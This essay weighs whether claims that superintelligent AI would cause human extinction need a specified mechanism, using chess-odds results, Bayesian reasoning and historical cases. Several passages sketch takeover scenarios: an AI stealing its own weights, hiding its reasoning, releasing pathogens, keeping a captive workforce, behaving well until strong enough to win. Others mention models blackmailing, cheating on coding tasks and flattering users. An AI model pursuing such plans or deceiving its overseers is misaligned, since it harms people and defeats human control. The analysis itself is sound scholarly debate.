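Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the underlying idea in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A weak chess player can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster without being able to guess Kasparov's next move. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict where the car will end up without knowing the turns it will take. The visitor only has to believe that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the roads.

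Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody builds an agent that is far more capable than humans.
2. The agent wants an outcome that humans would not survive.
3. Many routes lead to that outcome.
4. The agent will therefore find a route, even though nobody can say which one.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the first two steps in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises their reasons. Switches in computer chips flip far faster than neurons fire, and software can copy itself in minutes. Companies train AI systems to succeed at tasks, which Yudkowsky and Soares think also trains the systems to want things, and nobody can identify those wants by examining the billions of numbers inside a model. Kraus replies that engineers, unlike natural selection, can pause the process, test what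 they have and change it.

Suppose that Yudkowsky and Soares are right about both steps. The conclusion still depends on the routes. Having many of them helps a great deal if they are independent. With *n* routes that each have a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If fifty independent routes each have a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. But if every route requires the AI to keep its computers running after the engineers and power-station workers are dead, and the chance of managing that is 10%, then the overall chance cannot exceed 10%, however many routes there are. RAND's researchers named four abilities that an AI would need in every case they studied, so their routes were far from independent.

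In the chess and airport examples, confidence that a route exists comes from experience. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay made this point about Kasparov, whose record shows that he can defeat ordinary masters. Likewise, people have driven the road to the airport. No AI has a record of defeating humanity, so anyone who makes the argument has to support the third step in some other way. Most have used example stories and comparisons with games.

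### Yudkowsky's lower bound

In Yudkowsky's best-known story, from 2022, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It then persuades or bribes someone who doesn't know who the customer is to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria", machines with a diamond-like carbon structure that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. Winds carry them around the world. They settle in people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment.

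Unlike most of the answers given in September 2026, this one has a fourth link, because people could not hide from the air and would get no warning. Yudkowsky offers it as a lower bound. Early critics doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since largely done so. The machines remain hypothetical, though, and in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* the blogger titotal disputed their use as a lower bound. Titotal had first questioned Philip Moriarty, a professor at Nottingham, about experiments in assembling structures atom by atom.

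Yudkowsky later began calling the machines "covalently bonded", after the strong bonds between the carbon atoms in diamond. titotal objected that every living bacterium is full of covalent bonds too. In the discussion of *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, Yudkowsky answered that a material is only as strong as its weakest joint, like steel beams held together with sticky tape. He said that weak forces hold folded proteins together, and that evolution, which works by small changes, could not reach sturdier designs that need several changes at once. Other commenters pointed out that ordinary diamond is brittle and that bone resists cracking at least as well, which Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't expected. Another commenter found that some engineered diamonds are much tougher than either. The exchange concerns whether materials stronger than flesh are possible, which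 hardly anyone doubts. A lower bound also requires showing that the machines could copy themselves in the open air.

In the same discussion, one commenter suggested replacing the materials science with pandemics, perhaps ten a month. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that a superintelligence "needs its own manufacturing infrastructure" before it can safely kill the people who keep its computers running. In his own version, the AI takes over algae, which already copy themselves using sunlight, and makes them build its hardware. He also worried that pandemics would make people think of film plots in which the humans win.

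Another commenter had already been using a pandemic scenario that avoids this objection. The AI controls a medicine that delays the disease without curing it, and supplies it only to a small workforce, who maintain the computers and start building the AI's industry while everyone else dies. The commenter had tried this scenario on fewer than ten people, and reported that sceptics found it more convincing and "less sci-fi" than nanotechnology.

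These few conversations prove little about audiences in general. But Yudkowsky and the commenter agree on the conclusion, and they differ in that Yudkowsky wants a mechanism that completes his argument, while the commenter wants one that listeners will accept. A listener persuaded by a pandemic scenario without the captive workforce has accepted a step that Yudkowsky thinks does not work.

### One scenario and five categories

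The 2025 book tells a longer story about an AI called Sable. In Kraus's summary, Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology labs, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. The pandemic doesn't have to kill everyone, because the factories come later.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer this scenario as a forecast. In *One Extinction Scenario*, part of the book's online supplement, they concede that any particular path becomes very unlikely after a few choices. A story with ten turning points, each 80% likely to go as told, has an 11% chance of coming true in full. They think the outcome is "more predictable than the pathway", because many paths lead to it.

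Sable is therefore an illustration, so refuting one step of the story does little to weaken the book's thesis. Kraus instead treats the story's obstacles as chances to intervene. Sable has to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), hide its reasoning and get into a lab, and tighter security or a cheap monitoring system might have stopped it at each point. If most of the other paths also begin with an unnoticed theft, preventing thefts blocks most of them at once.

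*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) answers the question "But how?" by sorting scenarios according to who intends the killing: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI. These categories cover every possible case by definition, and would do so even if AI were harmless, so the completeness of the list is no evidence that any of the scenarios will happen.

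Each category comes with a story. In the first, nobody intends the killing, but a machine economy turns farmland over to solar panels and people starve. In the second, automated drones escalate a war between states. In the third, a robotics company fighting several governments releases a pathogen for which only its own staff have a vaccine. In the fourth, terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until they have removed the flaws in their plan. In the fifth, AI systems that have already taken power harvest the living world, including people, for fuel and building material. Only the fifth story clearly leaves no survivors. The others end with "most", "almost all" or "most or all" people dead. Critch and Tsimerman count the killing of almost everyone as omnicide, so these outcomes meet their definition, but they fall short of extinction.

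The argument from capability also doesn't support the starvation scenario, in which nobody is looking for a way to kill people. That scenario depends on the economic claim that machines would outbid people for land and that people would have lost the power to prevent it.

### Chess with missing pieces

Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to general audiences, compared humanity fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles saw little point in working out the details of such a defeat. Chess ratings even put a number on it. If two players' ratings differ by *D* points, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

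1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), tested the comparison. titotal's rating is about 1100, and the chess engine Stockfish 14 is rated about 3549. The gap of 2,449 points gives an expected score of roughly one in 1.3 million.

Then titotal took away some of Stockfish's pieces. The engine lost nine games out of ten without its queen and about half without two bishops. When it was missing only a rook, titotal needed around 50 games to win one. titotal exchanged pieces at every opportunity, because even trades made the lead larger in proportion. On the usual scale, where a queen counts nine and a pawn one, titotal started 39 points to 30 ahead with the extra queen, and was 27 to 18 ahead once all the bishops and knights had gone. titotal concluded that a big enough advantage in resources defeats any level of intelligence, and that humans might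 have such an advantage over a rogue AI they caught early.

Volunteers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela, to play with pieces missing, which Stockfish was not built to do. The results below, all from 2025, come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. Larry Kaufman is a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, and Hikaru Nakamura is one of the strongest players in the world.

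| Leela plays without | Opponent | Pace | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet, usually about a minute each | Drew the match |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz, a few minutes each | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Club players and masters, average rating 2166 | Classical, 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

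By the end of the year, a human needed to be nearly as strong as an international master (rated around 2400) to break even in blitz against Leela without its queen. titotal, rated 1100, had beaten Stockfish nine times out of ten with the same advantage. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a later challenge in which Leela played without its queen against opponents without a knight. It scored over 86% in its first 300 games, mostly against titled players. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move, and only Jeffery Xiong, an elite blitz player, finished ahead of Leela, by 20 to 14.

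These results weaken titotal's because they show that titotal measured how Stockfish plays without a queen, not the limit of what skill can do without one. Stockfish looks for moves that hold up against perfect replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses to perfect replies, so it has little reason to choose the move a human is most likely to answer badly. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Choosing at random protects a player from being outguessed but wins nothing extra from an opponent who keeps picking rock. The Leela bots trained against networks that imitate human play, including its mistakes. They also avoid exchanges because, as Kaufman notes, it is better to be behind by nine to eight than by five to four. This keeps a human from using titotal's method. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, adds that creating tension matters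 much more in these games than finding the best moves.

So a capable system may fail at something only because nobody has trained it for the task, which helps Yudkowsky's side. But the bots also have limits. In Jerusalem, where the humans had hours to think, Leela's rook-odds play was worth about 600 rating points less than in blitz. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that the public statistics overstate the engine's strength, because people who start winning regularly stop playing or move to a harder setting. One commenter there, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, eventually beat Leela when it had no bishops or knights. With so few pieces, Leela had too few options for its superior search to make much difference.

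Some chess positions can't be won, however skilled the player. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows one where White has extra pieces but can't break through. Beginners can see that it is a draw, though Stockfish rates it as winning for White. The essay's point, that an engine with such blind spots still beats every human, is true, but the position is also a small counterexample to the idea that a skilled enough agent will always find a way. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur, exploited something similar against the rook-odds bot. He drew five of fourteen games by blocking the board with pawns and shuffling his king back and forth, and lost the other nine.

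Nobody knows what advantage in a struggle between people and a machine would correspond to a queen in chess. titotal lists secrecy, new technology and betrayal among the factors that would help the cleverer side, and dependence on human electricity among those that would hurt it. The Leela bots also benefited from practice, having played over a million games by December 2025 with no consequences for losing. An AI trying to wipe out humanity could rehearse in simulations, as the terrorists do in Critch and Tsimerman's story, but it could not practise against the real opponent without giving itself away.

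### What a mathematical proof can show

In the 2025 book, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time it finishes training. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, and in December 2025 Kraus called it arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics.

If an AI proves a conjecture that generations of experts failed to prove, it has found a route they missed, which supports one part of the argument. The proof is weaker evidence that a route to extinction exists or that an AI could follow one.

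In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof before anyone relies on it, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. A plan to build a new organism or seize a power grid depends on facts about the world that no proof checker can supply. Unlike a proof, a plan to kill everyone would also meet resistance as soon as people noticed it.

### Resources, experiments and replacement stories

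titotal's point about resources still deserves an answer even though the chess results have shifted. Militaries could destroy the buildings that house a rogue AI's servers. A commenter under titotal's essay replied that a malevolent AI would not reveal itself while it was weak, so the moment when humans had the advantage might pass without their knowing. Kraus adds that a superintelligence might also face billions of other capable AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans would not know how to keep those agents on their side. Both replies depend on things that people can investigate now, such as how well current systems hide their intentions and whether they collude.

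Physics also limits what a capable agent can do. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that people understand energy production so well that they will probably have already considered anything a superintelligence builds to produce energy. If so, unknown mechanisms are more likely in areas that people understand poorly, such as the details of the immune system, than in power engineering.

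Another objection is that an AI would have to run experiments, which take time. Some enthusiasts say it wouldn't need many. A reader commenting on the newsletter Understanding AI quotes the claim that a superintelligence would already be considering general relativity by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. The reader says people repeat this without understanding the theory or the arguments for it.

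Yudkowsky and Soares's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* takes a more moderate view. Their example is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, which is only two and a half times as fast, because the hour in the shop stays the same. In general, if a share *w* of a project's time is spent waiting for results, faster thinking alone can't speed up the project by more than a factor of 1/*w*.

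Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an intelligent agent would also spend less time waiting for results. It could get more out of old data, run many tests at once, or build a device that works whichever hypothesis turns out to be true. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because its scientists kept improving their methods, but that is a modest gain on a fifteen-year schedule. They concede that the need for data may limit an AI's speed, though less than most people suppose. The objection is therefore mainly about how long defenders would have to notice what was going on, and it does not show that the AI would fail in the end.

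Critics also complain that whenever they refute one story, another takes its place. Defenders answer that this is to be expected if the stories were only examples, since an amateur chess player who finds a good reply to one opening has not learned to beat a grandmaster. Whether repeated failures should lower anyone's confidence is a separate question, but it is reasonable to ask that each new story avoid the problem that defeated the last. The pandemic with a captive workforce does this, because the workforce keeps the AI's computers running. Changing "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" did not, because it left open whether anyone could build the machines.

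### Why a solar flare cannot borrow the argument

One of the first commenters on *Belief in Intelligence* objected to its Kasparov example. Nobody can calculate a pinball's path either, the commenter wrote, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and that doesn't make gravity intelligent. Others replied that the pinball is predictable for a different reason. Someone who knows the odds at every bounce can work out where the ball will probably go without considering any goal, whereas predicting Kasparov's win depends on knowing that he is trying to win. A driver who meets a closed road looks for another, but a ball stops if something blocks the hole. A chess player will also give up a piece to win the game twenty moves later, while water doesn't flow uphill in order to flow further down later.

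A solar storm, like the pinball, has no goal. If the voltage it induces across an implant is too small to stop a heart, neither the storm nor the implant will look for another way to stop it. The speaker who warned that "a solar flare, a pandemic or something" could kill all the carriers therefore has to identify the physical connection, and can't assume that some route will turn up.

A virus is an intermediate case. Yudkowsky counts natural selection as a process that, like intelligence, reaches results by steps nobody can predict. A doctor can reasonably expect a virus to evolve resistance to a drug without knowing which mutation will produce it. But selection favours variants that make more copies of themselves, and killing every host does not help them do that. A virus also cannot plan how to reach an island that has closed its harbour.

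The speaker could repair the argument by adding an attacker, such as a hostile government or an AI that searches the implant for flaws until it finds one. The capability argument would then apply, and a design used by nearly everyone would be an obvious target. But the flare would become irrelevant. The speaker would have to argue that such an attacker will exist and will want everyone dead, and would still have to explain what happens to people without an implant.

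## Whether a missing mechanism counts against a claim

Suppose the implant speaker no longer cites a solar flare and doesn't propose an attacker instead. Engineers spend some months looking for any way the device could kill its carriers and find none. A sceptic concludes that there probably isn't one. The speaker answers that the engineers don't know everything, so the danger is as great as before. How strongly the failed search supports the sceptic depends on how likely the engineers were to find a mechanism if one existed.

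The sceptic's argument at least relies on a search for a mechanism. People sometimes confuse it with a much worse argument, that a new technology will be fine because nobody knows what it will do. People who make this second argument are treating their ignorance as evidence of safety.

### How much an empty search proves

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a credence in the light of new evidence, shows what an empty search is worth. Let *L* mean that the implant is lethal, in the sense that it could kill nearly all its carriers, and let *N* mean that a search finds no mechanism. Then

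P(*L* | *N*) = P(*N* | *L*) × P(*L*) / [P(*N* | *L*) × P(*L*) + P(*N* | not *L*) × P(not *L*)].

The bar means "given", so P(*N* | *L*) is the chance that a lethal implant would hide its mechanism from this particular search.

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the search, the engineers' credence that the implant is lethal is 5%. If it is harmless, they will find no mechanism 95% of the time and mistakenly think they have found one the other 5%. If it is lethal, they will miss the mechanism 60% of the time. Finding no mechanism then lowers their credence only to (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95), or about 3.2%. If the search is thorough enough to miss a lethal implant's mechanism only 10% of the time, their credence falls to about 0.55%.

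| Chance that a lethal implant hides its mechanism | Credence after finding nothing | Credence after finding an apparent mechanism, before anyone checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55% | 49% |
| 60% | 3.2% | 30% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the speaker is right that failing to find a mechanism changes nothing, but must then accept that finding an apparent one would change nothing either. This is awkward for anyone who holds, as Yampolskiy does, that a superintelligence would use methods no human can think of. If that is so, the pathogens and drones that people have thought of are hardly evidence for the danger, just as their failure to think of a method is no evidence against it.

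The formula also helps assess critics' complaint that whenever they refute an AI scenario, a new one replaces it. If five independent searches each had a 60% chance of missing a real mechanism, and all five found nothing, they would together lower the 5% to about 0.5%. But searches are seldom independent, because engineers who share textbooks and instruments tend to miss the same things. Refuting a scenario should noticeably lower a person's confidence only if it was the best one its proponents could find.

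### Two people who were right

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. As evidence, he pointed to the matching coasts of Africa and South America and to the same fossils and rock formations on both sides of the Atlantic. But he could not explain what moved the continents. He suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that they were far too weak. Partly for this reason, many geologists rejected drift until the 1960s, when magnetic patterns in the ocean floor showed that it was spreading.

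At the Vienna maternity hospital where Ignaz Semmelweis worked, about one mother in ten died in the clinic staffed by doctors, compared with about one in twenty-five in the clinic staffed by midwives. The doctors also carried out autopsies. In 1847 Semmelweis made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the monthly death rate in their clinic fell from 18% in April to about 2% by the summer. He blamed particles from corpses but couldn't say what they were or how they caused fever. Many physicians were unconvinced, and germ theory, which would have explained the deaths, came years later.

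Semmelweis and Wegener were both right, and their critics gave too much weight to the missing mechanism. But both claims could be supported by evidence of the effect itself. Semmelweis recorded a drop in deaths when handwashing began, and geologists eventually accepted continental drift because of magnetic measurements, while they were still arguing about what moved the plates. When an effect has already been observed, a mechanism only explains it. Nobody has observed a technology causing human extinction, so the case that one could would have to rest mostly on a mechanism.

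For each such case there are others in which the sceptics were right. Homeopaths dilute many remedies until probably no molecule of the original substance remains. Chemists objected that nothing left could act on the patient, and researchers who ran careful trials found no reliable benefit over a placebo.

### Mechanisms that took decades to find

Wegener and Semmelweis could see an effect but lacked a mechanism for it. When chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were introduced, people knew of no mechanism by which they could cause serious harm, and didn't suspect there was one to look for. The chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed these gases in 1928 to replace refrigerants that were flammable or poisonous. In 1930, to show an audience that the gases were safe, Midgley breathed in a lungful and blew out a candle with it.

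The search for hazards from CFCs was thorough for fire and poisoning but did not cover damage to the ozone layer. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs are stable enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A year earlier, James Lovelock and two colleagues, who had measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, had written that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard". The hole in the Antarctic ozone layer that British researchers reported in 1985 was much deeper than anyone had predicted, because reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds were speeding up the damage.

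Scientists had known about nuclear weapons for 37 years before Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out in 1982 that smoke from a nuclear war could block sunlight. The next year Carl Sagan and four co-authors calculated how far temperatures might fall and called the result nuclear winter. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had already studied the worldwide effects of a nuclear war in 1975, but it considered the dust that explosions would raise and not the smoke from burning cities. Climate scientists still disagree about how much of that smoke would rise high enough to stay aloft for years.

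In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere by making the nitrogen in the air undergo fusion. Each fusing pair of nuclei would heat its neighbours until the whole atmosphere had burned. Because this was a definite mechanism, physicists could calculate whether it would work. Hans Bethe soon found that it would not, and a fuller report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller in 1946 explained why. Hot gas radiates its energy away faster than fusion can replace it, so the burning dies out. Even so, the report ended with the remark that the lack of experimental data "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". Bomb designers could still be wrong about fusion. In 1954, the Castle Bravo test exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

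In 1946, the one proposed mechanism by which nuclear weapons could cause a worldwide disaster was false, but there was probably a real one that nobody had proposed. The ignition report was correct, but anyone who took it as proof that nuclear weapons could not harm the whole planet's atmosphere would have been mistaken.

### Alarms that people remember

These examples can't show how often a warning without a mechanism turns out to be right. Teachers tell students about Wegener because he turned out to be right, and hardly anyone writes books about the many people whose theories lacked a mechanism and were wrong. Lists of false alarms have the opposite bias, because writers compile them to show that people worry too much.

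*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner's 2013 chapter in a European Environment Agency report, examines what became of 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. Most turned out to be real risks, open scientific questions, scares that governments had never acted on, or cases where reducing one risk had increased another. Only four were clear cases of a government acting against a danger that did not materialise: the 1976 swine flu campaign in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. The corn epidemic of 1970 was real, but the authorities prepared for a repeat in 1971 that did not come.

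The figure of four out of 88 doesn't show that people who raise alarms are usually right. The cases came from critics of regulation, so the ratio measures how reliable those critics' examples were, not how often warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner also required that a government had acted, which excludes every false alarm that officials ignored. They could classify most of the cases only because someone had identified a substance, an organism or a process to investigate.

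*On AI Doom* (2026), a newsletter essay, looks for past fears comparable to the current fear of AI. Biologists paused some genetic engineering in 1974 and resumed it the next year under safety rules, but they had not expected extinction. The millennium computer bug cost an estimated $300–600 billion to repair, and many systems would have failed without the repairs. Physicists never took seriously the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a dangerous black hole. The essay concludes that only nuclear weapons have caused a comparably lasting fear of extinction among experts. This weakens the argument that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong, because few of those predictions had comparable support. It also leaves only one past case to compare with AI.

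A fairer test would take every warning published in some past year, before anyone knew the outcome, and check how each one turned out. Even this would be a better test of warnings about ordinary harms than of warnings about extinction.

### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's alien ship

The economist Tyler Cowen set off the best-known dispute on this subject with his 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. Cowen wrote that nobody who saw the first printing presses foresaw their effects, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", by which he meant treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also warned that people talk themselves into pessimism because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated society would hold together.

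Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. People would not know what it was going to do, and that would not reassure them.

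Alexander then tries three ways of making Cowen's argument work:

- **Past inventions.** None of a hundred or so major inventions has killed everyone, which suggests a rate near zero. But one could also say that about a dozen times in human evolution a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor, which suggests a rate near 100%. Someone has to argue for one comparison over the other.
- **The number of possibilities.** If there are a hundred things the aliens might do and killing everyone is one of them, the chance may look like 1%. But anyone can lower that figure by inventing more harmless possibilities, so counting them proves nothing.
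- **The lack of evidence.** Early in 2020, according to Alexander, doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet done the studies.

In the coronavirus example, no one had searched, so the record would have been empty even if the virus were highly contagious. Finding nothing was about equally likely either way, so by Bayes' theorem the empty record should not change the credence that the virus is highly contagious.

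Cowen expected AI to do considerably more good than harm, but he did not write that everything would be fine, and he supported work on alignment and had helped to fund some of it. The weak point in his post is the step from specific scenarios to extinction in general. A particular nanotechnology scenario may be very unlikely, but the probability of extinction is the sum of the probabilities of all the scenarios that lead to it. If Cowen thinks this sum is small too, he needs a reason other than the improbability of each scenario.

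Cowen's remark about how easily people can describe destruction is stronger, and Alexander does not really answer it. It concerns how often people can tell a convincing but mistaken story of disaster about a harmless technology, which the table above put at 5% of cases. If imaginative people can do so for half of all harmless technologies, finding a convincing story raises a 5% credence that a technology is lethal only to about 9%, even if people would find a lethal technology's mechanism nine times out of ten. With the table's figure, the credence would have risen to 49%. Cowen's point is a good reason not to be impressed by the number of AI scenarios, but it gives no reason to think that the danger is absent.

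### The paper that Cowen could not find

A few weeks later, in Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), Cowen described looking for something more definite, a paper in a leading scientific journal that used a formal model to show that the risk from AI was high. He had asked GPT-4 and a number of people who ought to know, and concluded that no such paper existed. He argued that if the chance of catastrophe were 99%, 80% or even 30%, someone should be able to model how the parts fit together. He asked young readers what they would infer from such a gap in a less emotional subject, but added that the gap did not prove the claims wrong.

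Cowen made the same request for a mathematical model on the podcast EconTalk, as *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* records. Anyone worried about Covid-19 or climate change can point to models that state their assumptions and that researchers test against data. One reader replied that ten million years ago, nobody could have built a testable model showing that the descendants of chimpanzees threatened the descendants of ground sloths. The two lived on different continents, and a sloth could crush a chimpanzee. The model-builder would have had to speculate about the apes inventing weapons.

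Other readers tried to supply what Cowen wanted. *Where's the foom?* lists three papers that people suggested to him, including *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Another reader built a simple simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then much worse once they can deceive their overseers. Cowen reportedly agreed that the simulation was interesting but not evidence. A third reader offered $300 for a model of how fast an AI could improve itself, and proposed the sensible check that a model is flawed if it implies a self-improving AI should have destroyed humanity in 1982.

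Economists have since published formal work on AI catastrophe, including *The Economics of p(doom)* by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, which the newsletter Faster, Please! discusses. The term "p(doom)" means the probability of such a catastrophe. The paper assumes a chance of extinction and works out what it implies for human welfare, but Cowen had asked for a model that derives the probability.

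A missing mechanism counts against a claim only if we would expect to know the mechanism of a real danger, and the sloth story suggests that we might not. Physicists could settle the ignition question because they had equations for heat and radiation, but no such equations describe a contest between people and a cleverer opponent. The lack of equations is a much better excuse for someone who calls the risk uncertain and worrying than for someone who puts it above 90%, who should be able to show how they got that figure.

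### Puts, Nvidia and Pinker

*Mistakes in financial economics*, posted on Marginal Revolution in August 2026, quotes the journalist Tom Chivers, who thought that betting on a fall in the market was pointless for people who expect everyone to die. Cowen answered that most bad scenarios include a stage of alarm before the end. Worried people could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts, which are contracts that pay out when prices drop, and collect during that stage, but few do.

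Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replied that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it had paid off well. That makes sense if AI makes companies rich before it becomes dangerous. Cowen's test applies to only some mechanisms. Worsening attacks on infrastructure would give an investor time to profit, but in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story everyone dies at the same moment, so there would be no warning in share prices.

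Cowen has called the psychologist Steven Pinker's view close to his own. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people who fear AI build long chains of abstract reasoning, adding one doubtful assumption after another. In autumn 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and set out his objections in writing. One was that any intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

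In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered that each generation of models has been more capable than the last and that nobody has a good argument for where this will stop. He recalled that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome failures in simple arithmetic, and that GPT-4 then overcame them. In the part of the letter on intelligence, Alexander defends the first step of the capability argument but does not try to show how a more capable agent would kill everyone.

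Pinker responded on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He opens with the *AI 2027* passage about pathogens and drones, under the heading "Really? Really?", which Alexander had wanted to say after each of Pinker's sentences. The editors of Axios had criticised Coxon and Hubinger for giving too little detail, whereas Pinker presented a detailed mechanism as obviously far-fetched. A mechanism gives sceptics something to check, but it need not make them more willing to believe the claim. According to Pinker, Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three.

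### Lottery tickets and cookies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, goes further than Alexander. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) concedes that predicting exactly what a superintelligence would do seems impossible, but argues that this uncertainty doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as not knowing whether a lottery ticket will win doesn't give it a 50% chance. The essay argues that most of the goals an AI might have would be bad for people, so a bad outcome is more likely. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon.

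The lottery comparison correctly shows that ignorance does not mean even odds. It needs much more support before it can justify an estimate of 90%, because a lottery draws tickets at random, while AI companies train their systems on human writing and reward some behaviour over other behaviour. Alexander's objection to counting harmless things that aliens might do applies equally to counting harmful things that an AI might want. MIRI does offer reasons to think that training will fail to instil the right goals, and its estimate depends on those reasons, with little added by the number of possible goals.

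Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar objection to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that when a colleague brings cookies to the office, nobody concludes that the cookies are poisoned, even though most conceivable motives for sharing food may be sinister. The three were replying to critics who say their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the question, but the example is fair. It is less reassuring about AI, because people have long experience of colleagues and none of superintelligent machines.

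### What could refute the claim

Barnett and his co-authors mainly object that the theory cannot be refuted. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand proof from an existing hostile superintelligence, but they ask for predictions about weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI models blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, and regard them as signs of alien drives. Barnett and his co-authors reply that people do these things too. They also complain that when a chatbot behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares say it was trained to appear friendly and that its behaviour reveals little about its motives. A chatbot's behaviour cannot support the theory if the theory fits both good and bad behaviour.

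The charge of untestability is mostly made against claims about the goals of AI systems, but it can also be made against claims about mechanisms. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that no observation can strictly refute a statement like "some mechanism exists", because there is always somewhere left to look. The same is true of "there is a white raven", yet a thorough search can still make it much less likely that one exists. A claim becomes untestable in practice when the person making it will not say, before the search, which result would count against it.

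Other arguments fail because they apply equally well to every technology. Noahpinion's *My thoughts on AI safety* observes that one can argue for unforeseen catastrophe from genetic engineering, social media or video games, and that universal literacy and falling child mortality may already have doomed humanity to dwindle away. An argument that is just as convincing for literacy as for AI isn't a reason to fear AI in particular. The capability argument avoids this objection because it depends on an agent that looks for a way to achieve its goal, and literacy involves no such agent.

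Its supporters have also made one prediction that could have failed, which is that machines would come to rival people across a wide range of intellectual work. Many critics doubted this, but Alexander can now point to an OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Like other mathematical results, this one does not test the later steps of the argument.

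Whether anyone can test the later steps in time depends on how AI systems gain power. Barnett and his colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems, like Microsoft, would be hard for governments to switch off but unable to conquer the world. They think engineers would see and correct failures during those years, and that the failures would show which theory of AI motives was right. Yudkowsky and Soares think a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to win. If they are right, safe and dangerous systems would both behave well during the middle period, and only evidence from inside them, such as signs of hidden plans, could tell them apart.

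## How detail changes the probability people give

Psychologists have mostly found that people who read how a disaster might happen tend to think it more likely than people who read only that it might happen. Pinker had the opposite reaction to *AI 2027*, citing its pathogens and drones as a reason not to believe it.

By the rules of probability, this is backwards. Every case in which a solar flare kills the implant carriers is also a case in which something kills them. For any outcome *E* and mechanism *M*, therefore,

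P(*M* and *E*) ≤ P(*E*).
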